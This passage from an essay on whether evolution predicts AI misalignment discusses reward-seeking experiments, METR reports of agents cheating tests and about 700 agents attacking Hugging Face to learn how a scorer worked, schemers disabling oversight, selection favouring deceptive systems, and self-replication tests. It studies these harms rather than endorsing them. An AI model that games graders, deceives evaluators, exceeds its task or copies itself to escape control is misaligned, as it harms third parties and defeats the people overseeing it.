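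Humans are also only one product of evolution. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* notes that evolution also made bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that plants hold about 80 per cent of the carbon in living things and humans about 0.01 per cent. Supporters of the argument can correctly answer that trees have no goals to compare with fitness, but this leaves them with a single case, because only humans can understand the idea of fitness and reject it.

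### What evolution could shape

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that this single case has an explanation that does not apply to AI. Genes specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but people form their values during their lives, so evolution could affect those values only indirectly. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by shaping only its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the parameters the system uses to think.

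Ancestral humans also had no concept of inclusive fitness, so none of them could have valued it, and selection could not favour people who did. AI models, by contrast, learn about human values from an enormous amount of text. Pope concludes that humans would have been indifferent to fitness even in a world where inner misalignment never affected AI.

Pope's first point depends on the unsettled question of how much learning within a lifetime shapes the mind. Steven Byrnes, whose view is close to Pope's, wrote in his reply to CuriousApe11 that Yudkowsky and Soares are nearer to Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give such learning a smaller role. If many human motives are largely innate, evolution shaped them more directly than Pope allows.

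Critics also reply that gradient descent makes whatever small changes improve the score, without singling out the parameters that hold a system's values, so it could produce a messy mix of motives as evolution did. They add that our ancestors had related concepts, such as their descendants and the power of their family. Pope accepts this and notes that people do tend to value these things. On his account, creatures come to value concepts that they have and that training rewards.

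That is encouraging only if training leads the model to pursue the intended concept. A language model that has a concept of human welfare also has a concept of a grader's approval, and acting on either may earn the same score. Pope's explanation of the human case therefore does not show which one a model will come to pursue.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has proposed selective breeding as a better comparison than natural selection. He thinks that breeding clever animals for friendliness could plausibly work until they were far more capable than people are now, if the breeders were careful and checked each generation for signs of trouble. Breeding is more like training in one way, because breeders and developers both have aims and can make corrections. However, breeders also have to judge by behaviour, and a clever enough animal could behave well to be chosen.

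Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, asks whether the human case adds anything to the more general argument that many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training, so nobody should assume that a system has the intended one. This argument is a reason for concern whether or not humans care about their genes. Garfinkel even thinks it would be more worrying if humans cared only about inclusive fitness.

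Garfinkel suggests looking at how particular human dispositions carried over to new conditions. Our ancestors were often punished for killing but sometimes benefited from it, and on high estimates the average ancestor killed about 0.25 people. Most people today have a strong aversion to murder. The aversion varies between individuals, gives way under strong enough incentives, and seems weaker for methods unlike those our ancestors used, such as drone strikes. He gives this result a B minus as a precedent for training AI systems not to kill.

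His respondent concedes that human evolution is not much evidence of anything once someone accepts the general argument, but still uses it as a counterexample to the hope that the simplest goal consistent with training will be the intended one. The respondent finds the murder example only slightly reassuring, since AI systems will train in conditions unlike those of early humans.

The better Pope's explanation of human indifference to fitness is, the less evidence that indifference provides about AI. Some invented probabilities show how much his dispute with his critics matters. Suppose that someone gives even odds to two views: that training usually instils its criterion, and that it usually does not. If human indifference to fitness were 30 per cent likely on the first view and 99 per cent likely on the second, observing it should raise the second view from 50 to 77 per cent. If Pope's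 special reasons made that indifference 90 per cent likely even on the first view, the second should rise only to 52 per cent.

### Three kinds of motive

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out the possibilities for AI in their behavioural selection model, without relying on human evolution. The model treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", which are ways of thinking that influence a system's actions. It asks which patterns would act, during training, so as to keep their influence after training ends. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen describes three kinds, and each has a rough counterpart in animals:

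| Kind | What it pursues | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence after training, for its own sake | A squirrel that stores nuts in order to pass on its genes |
| Schemer | A long-term goal of its own, for which it first needs to do well in training | A king who has children only to secure his throne |
| Kludge | A collection of proxies that scored well in training | A squirrel that simply wants to hide nuts |

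The three can behave identically in training and differently later. A schemer might disable oversight once it could do so without consequences, whereas a kludge with a drive to pass tests would be unlikely to carry out an unfamiliar plan competently. Selection on behaviour cannot favour one of them over the others, just as it cannot favour one of several equally fit genotypes on a neutral network, so the kind that emerges depends on which one training reaches most easily.

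Mallen admits that the model leaves out how an AI might change its own motives by reflecting on them, which he thinks could be the dominant cause of those motives. He also says that culture explains a huge amount of human motivation, more than ancestral selection does, and he expects AI motives to keep changing after training. If he is right about people, critics of arguments based on contraception have another reason to doubt that low birth rates show much about what selection put into the brain.

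### Evidence from trained models

Researchers can also study trained models directly, as Langosco and colleagues did with their mouse, and much of the recent work concerns large language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes language models that flatter users or give needlessly long answers, and image models that draw oversized boxes around objects, which raises their scores. These behaviours show that models often do what raises a score instead of what people wanted, but not whether a model has the score as a goal or merely acquired habits that raised it.

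Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describe a test that can better tell these apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about its grader guide its behaviour. A model that serves its developers and one that serves the grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The team therefore made models believe that the grader rewarded the opposite of what the developers wanted.

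To do this, the team trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both sets described only the preferences and gave no examples of AI behaviour for the models to imitate. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

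The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Beliefs about the grader came to matter far more during training. The team found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. Models increasingly followed the grader over users and developers, while their choices between parties other than the grader changed little. This counts against the explanation that later models had just absorbed all the documents better.

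Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for each copy. A version of the model that had learned to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

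The results are the best direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue its grader's approval, but they come mostly from coding, and the trend varied between tasks. The o3 versions tested were not the ones the public used, and safety training might have changed the outcome. The test also can't distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, since both would do what the grader rewards while they are being observed.

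There are signs of the same thing in another family of models. Højmark and colleagues report that in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

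Two reports from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describe more recent models. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR was trying to estimate how long a task, measured by the time a human would need, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR was mainly testing capabilities, and it notes that the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the report is better evidence that the model cheated than of why it did.

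In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a computer security benchmark when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended, so they looked for ways to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

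The agents already had answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that it would also check how they had obtained them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents spent days trying to satisfy this imagined requirement, which is what Højmark and colleagues mean by reward-seeking.

The agents did some things that a wish for a high score does not explain. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The sacrifice was sometimes small, since these agents often had little budget left or thought the scorer would reject them anyway. Many agents joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their "peers", although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. This mixture of motives looks more like a kludge than single-minded pursuit of reward. METR did not investigate how training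 had produced these motives, and it relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

### How much weight the analogy can bear

This evidence fits the argument from evolution less neatly than it may seem. In that argument, humans are a warning because they do not pursue the criterion that selected them. A model that breaks a promise because it believes the grader will reward doing so is pursuing its criterion, or something very close to it. The human equivalent would be a man who spends his life donating to sperm banks to have as many children as possible. The developers' criterion did not match what they wanted, and the model learned it too well, so strictly speaking this is not inner misalignment.

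The difference also affects how developers can fix the problem. If training leaves a system with crude urges, developers can look for situations where those urges misfire and train the system on those situations. This may fail with a reward-seeker, because it will learn what the grader rewards in the new situations too and keep pursuing approval everywhere else.

The human case still proves that selection on behaviour can produce a mind that understands the selection criterion but does not care about it. We can't infer from it how often this happens, because it is one case with special causes. We also can't reliably infer how harmful the result would be, because that depends on whether we judge humans by population, birth rates or intentions. I would adjust an estimate of the danger only slightly based on the human case, and I would give considerably more weight to measurements on trained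 models.

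## Whether selection among AI systems favours independence from people

Training adjusts one model until it scores well. People then choose among the finished models. Companies release some and abandon others, customers pick the ones they like, and developers build new models from the designs, data and code that worked. This selection determines which systems people copy, so it could change which goals are common among AI systems even if training gave every model exactly the goals its developers intended. A population of AI systems might therefore evolve, whether or not training by gradient descent resembles evolution.

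### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the best-known case that such evolution would go badly. He argues from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He supports the first premise with Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary because armies and companies want different things from them. New systems resemble older ones because developers reuse what worked. Some systems also spread more than others, and a design can spread without reproducing. For example, Microsoft ended Internet Explorer in 2022 in favour of Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design spread because a rival chose to imitate it.

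Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent will have more options and generally do better. Rivals will then copy it or lose business. Competition also pushes companies to stop checking their agents' work. The agents that last may be those that are hard to remove, for example because they run part of a power grid. Careful developers can't prevent this on their own, because less careful developers will build systems that outcompete theirs.

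The strength of this pressure depends on what people do about the agents they catch. Suppose that lawbreaking agents start with 1 per cent of the market and spread 5 per cent faster than law-abiding ones in each round of copying. After 100 rounds they have 57 per cent. But if people find and scrap 10 per cent of the lawbreaking agents in every round, the ratio of lawbreaking to law-abiding agents is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 each time, and the lawbreaking agents eventually disappear. Scrapping about 4.8 per cent per round would keep their share constant.

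### Domesticated AI

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions do not specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are domesticated by this test, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself.

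Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might want lethal AI. Boudry and Friederich argue only that the outcome depends on what breeders want, so there is no general tendency towards selfishness. They add that engineers make large, planned changes and that companies borrow freely from one another, which makes AI development less like Darwinian evolution than Hendrycks suggests.

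Hendrycks would reply that competition overrides what any one breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer in competitive industries. Airlines compete on safety, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. These cases show that competition doesn't always erode safety. But everyone notices when a plane crashes, and the victims include the airline's customers. The comparison with AI is weaker for faults that buyers can't see or that harm other people. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry himself mentions cigarettes, which companies designed to be as appealing and addictive as possible. He blames the harm on human intentions, not blind evolution. That may be true, but cigarettes also show that selection by people can produce things that are very bad for them.

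Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what could happen if AI systems "went feral", as domestic animals do when they escape human control and choose their own mates. Several conditions would have to hold:

- The systems copy themselves without human supervision.
- The copies differ in ways that later copies inherit.
- They compete for resources such as computing time and money.
- This continues for many generations.

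Such a process could start by accident or on purpose. Boudry and Friederich expect that it could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

A 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels makes much the same distinction. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarises it as one between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. The three are more worried than Boudry that breeding itself could fail. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help the systems escape, whereas farmers select cows for milk, which doesn't help a cow escape. Boudry replies that chess programs far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control than before. This is good evidence that ability at one task does not bring a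 wish to escape, but weaker evidence about agents that people train to plan, use computers and overcome obstacles.

Another objection is that AI systems have many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and some users will select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that crops and dogs had thousands of breeders too, and that a variety of aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. His answer is reasonable, but a few dangerous lineages might still cause serious harm.

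Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and that tests can miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also worked without understanding genetics. However, a hidden fault in an AI model is present in every copy, so it can harm many more people than one vicious dog can.

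### Harris's model of self-designing AI

When Hendrycks's paper appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that its extreme conclusions needed a formal model. Harris, who also derived the formula for narrow and broad fitness peaks, has since built such a model for AI systems that design their own successors.

The model starts with a single program. Each program suggests successors with probabilities that depend only on how it works. No design ever recurs, so the possible programs form an endless branching tree. People don't control which successors a program suggests, but they decide how much computing to give its descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. If program *n* has fitness $f_n$ and suggests program *m* with probability $Q_{mn}$, the amount of *m* in the next generation is

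$$y_m(t+1) = \sum_n Q_{mn}\, f_n\, y_n(t)$$

Eigen's equation for clouds of genotypes is similar, but it allows mutations to lead back to earlier genotypes. In this model, the population moves to new programs in every generation and never settles into a fixed cloud.

A program's success in the long run depends on its descendants. Let $Z_n(s)$ be the total amount of descendants that one unit of program *n* has after *s* generations. Harris defines the program's lineage exponent as

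$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

where this limit exists. It is the geometric mean, over generations, of the descendants' average fitness. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 2. After ten generations, one unit of A has become 3 units and one unit of B has become 512. The lineage exponents are 1 and 2. People gave A three times as much computing as B because they judged it the better program, yet more than 99 per cent of the final population descends from B.

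A descendant's exponent can't exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. If every program has an exponent, branches with a lower exponent than the original program shrink to a negligible share of the population.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program suggests only one successor, with half its own fitness, all programs in a generation are identical, so the covariance term of the Price equation is zero and fitness falls towards zero through the transmission term. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI system to design less intelligent successors, but a temporary decline might be necessary for later success, as it could be for a lineage that has to abandon a working design.

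His "locking" condition is enough to make fitness rise in the long run. Each program must have at least a fixed chance η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. If there is also an upper limit on the fitness programs can reach, mean fitness approaches that limit. For example, let the limit be 2 and η be 10 per cent. At most 90 per cent of the successors of unlocked programs are unlocked, so the unlocked group multiplies by at most 1.8 per generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 outgrows it, and a later locked line with a fitness of 1.99 outgrows that one.

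Under a weaker condition, each program has at least a 10 per cent chance of a successor that is no less fit than itself. This guarantees only that the geometric mean of fitness stays above about 0.2 in the long run, a tenth of the limit. Locking preserves programs' gains in fitness, as stopping the correct wheels preserved progress on Arthur's lock. In this model, selection raises fitness reliably only when something preserves what already works, so optimisation depends on a kind of robustness.

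### Why selection can favour deception

Harris also considers a case in which people give computing power to systems that seem useful. Fitness is then the sum of contributions from real ability and from deceiving the evaluators. If programs pass on these two traits independently, and locking and the upper limit both hold, Harris proves that both contributions approach their highest reachable values. Suppose ability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3. An honest system with the highest ability has a fitness of 10, and an equally able and maximally deceptive one has 13. Over ten generations, the deceptive system's lineage grows almost 14 times as much as the honest one's.

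Boudry and Friederich argue that deception can't explain how selfishness evolved, because a system would need selfish aims before it had a reason to hide them. That may be true of deliberate scheming, but in Harris's model misleading behaviour spreads because evaluators reward it, whether or not the programs have aims.

Boudry also argues that language models only appear to deceive, because a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. But it does depend on this if users' or evaluators' opinions influence which models developers keep and build on. His stronger point is that companies retrain models when they notice deception, so deception can reduce fitness. Selection then favours honesty if evaluators detect most deception, but it could favour better concealment if they detect only clumsy attempts.

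Harris tentatively suggests using automated tests instead of human judgement to allocate computing. This would remove selection for deceiving human evaluators, though he accepts that systems might still exploit the tests. That risk is real, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Harris also shows that fitness can approach its maximum without making people safe, because high average fitness does not compensate for a rare program if that program can cause unlimited harm.

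Harris calls the model extremely simplified. It leaves out communication, alliances and strategic competition between AI systems. Programs can't change how they design successors in response to other programs or to people, and they can't merge or reuse parts of one another's code, although developers do share techniques. A real product's success depends on its rivals, but a program's fitness in the model doesn't depend on which other programs exist. The proof about deception therefore shows how a badly chosen criterion can go wrong, but not how likely this is in the AI industry.

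### What AI systems depend on

The optimisation account directs attention to the criterion by which people or markets decide which systems to copy. On this account, domesticated AI should become more useful if buyers can recognise usefulness, and more deceptive if they can't. The robustness account directs attention to what the systems need and whether doing without it would help them spread:

| What a system needs | Who supplies it now | When independence from the supplier would help it spread |
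|---|---|---|
| Approval | Developers, customers and regulators | When it can obtain computing without anyone choosing it |
| Money | Customers and investors | When it can earn or steal its own |
| Computing | Owners of computers and data centres | When it can use machines without their owners' permission |
| Chips and electricity | Factories, power companies and their workers | When machines can run the whole supply chain |

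The rule for whether bacteria keep a gene, *fb* > *c*, gives a rough idea of when selection favours independence. Suppose the ability to run without an owner's permission slows a system's spread by 2 per cent per round, and a system without it leaves no copies if its owner cuts it off. Selection then favours the ability only if owners cut off systems in more than 2 per cent of rounds. If developers also scrap 10 per cent of the systems with this ability each round, the threshold rises to about 12 per cent.

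As long as companies readily supply successful models with chips and power, selection should tend to keep those models dependent on people, much as it kept the bacteria inside aphids dependent on their hosts. Selection should instead favour independence if systems could survive elsewhere and people often tried to shut them down. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare imperfect control of self-copying AI to the widespread use of antibiotics, which selects for resistant bacteria.

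People can also become dependent on AI. If a company gives a job to an AI system and its staff forget how to do it, the company has to keep the system even if the work is no better than before. This resembles constructive neutral evolution, in which a protein comes to need a partner that was once unnecessary. heise online's *Research* reports that the biologist Michael Hochberg thinks humans and AI might be merging into a new evolutionary individual. He says that such transitions often involve a loss of autonomy but have led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. If humans became parts of such an individual, it could be stable while they lost their independence.

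### Tests of self-replication

A system can't escape selection by people unless it can copy itself without their help. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute used RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups, to test the skills needed for this. The tasks covered obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's parameters, installing copies on other computers and keeping them running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, but in only 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and steal parameters protected by simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably.

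In December 2025 the institute reported that two leading models had succeeded in more than 60 per cent of its self-replication tests. It still considered attempts unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions, and had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate. Newer models are more capable, so these results may understate what AI systems can do now.

In 2025 Xudong Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves without human intervention. Müller and colleagues cite this result and a 2026 paper in which language models exploited weaknesses in other computers and copied themselves onto them. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

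A lineage spreads only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before someone removes it. If each copy tries to enter 20 computers and succeeds 4 per cent of the time, it makes an average of 0.8 new copies, and the lineage ends after an average of five copies, counting the first. At 6 per cent it makes 1.2, and after 20 generations there are about 38 copies for each original. Success rates in a test don't establish this average, because real targets differ from the test machines and defenders can respond.

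Selection also requires copies to vary. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses replicate without any source of variation, so they are at most marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. AI systems might introduce variation by modifying their own copies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess the whole system around a model, including its capacity to replicate and vary, and set measurable thresholds for when controls apply.

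If such systems did escape, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and the people who defend against them, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He thinks domesticated AI would help hunt the feral kind. A commenter on his essay adds that feral dogs keep many of the traits bred into them, so escaped AI systems might keep some of their docility too. These comparisons make permanent victory by the first escaped system seem less likely. But ordinary computer viruses can't plan, and the comparison with dogs doesn't show how long docility would last if selection favoured other traits.

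The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Boudry objects to their general appeal to precaution because avoiding a technology can also do harm, as he argues it did with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

### Competition in the long run

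Competition could also erode human values without any system escaping. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined digital minds that could copy themselves and reorganise their own abilities. If enjoyment, art or even consciousness used resources without helping a mind to compete, minds that gave them up might displace those that kept them. With a disadvantage of 1 per cent per generation, the number of minds that kept them would fall about 150-fold relative to the others in 500 generations.

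In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence through ordinary economic and political competition. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's labour, spending and cooperation. If AI could replace these, institutions would lose less by neglecting people, and those that spent fewer resources on them might outcompete the rest. Institutions would then stop depending on people without any AI system needing to seek independence.

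People might not accept this. They might still protect their interests by owning property, voting and using AI advisers. But those protections would have to survive pressure from competitors that gained by weakening them.

Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano have separately argued that selection need not destroy values that seem to make an agent less competitive. An agent that cares about happiness in the distant future has as much reason as any other to save resources and expand now. If it can postpone spending those resources on happiness, it avoids the 1 per cent disadvantage while competition lasts. This works only if the agent passes its values on faithfully, as Harris's locked programs do, and eventually becomes secure enough to act on them.

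Boudry and Friederich are more optimistic because they expect intelligence to replace blind selection. People already control much of the breeding of domestic species, and superintelligent AI would presumably plan its own development even more carefully. This is plausible for a single system in full control. But if many systems compete, selection still determines whose successors become common, even if each system plans its own carefully.

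Coordination could change the outcome. Bostrom considers a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which could make socially valuable ways of life competitive again. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the struggles that drive selection. Partial coordination may be enough while people still control copying, as in the example where scrapping 5 per cent of lawbreaking agents per round reversed their advantage. Controlling systems that copy themselves would be harder, because any that authorities missed could keep multiplying.

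Like a lone planet, a singleton would have no rival to replace it if it failed. It could stop competition from eroding human values, but it could equally preserve bad values or keep a bad government in power.
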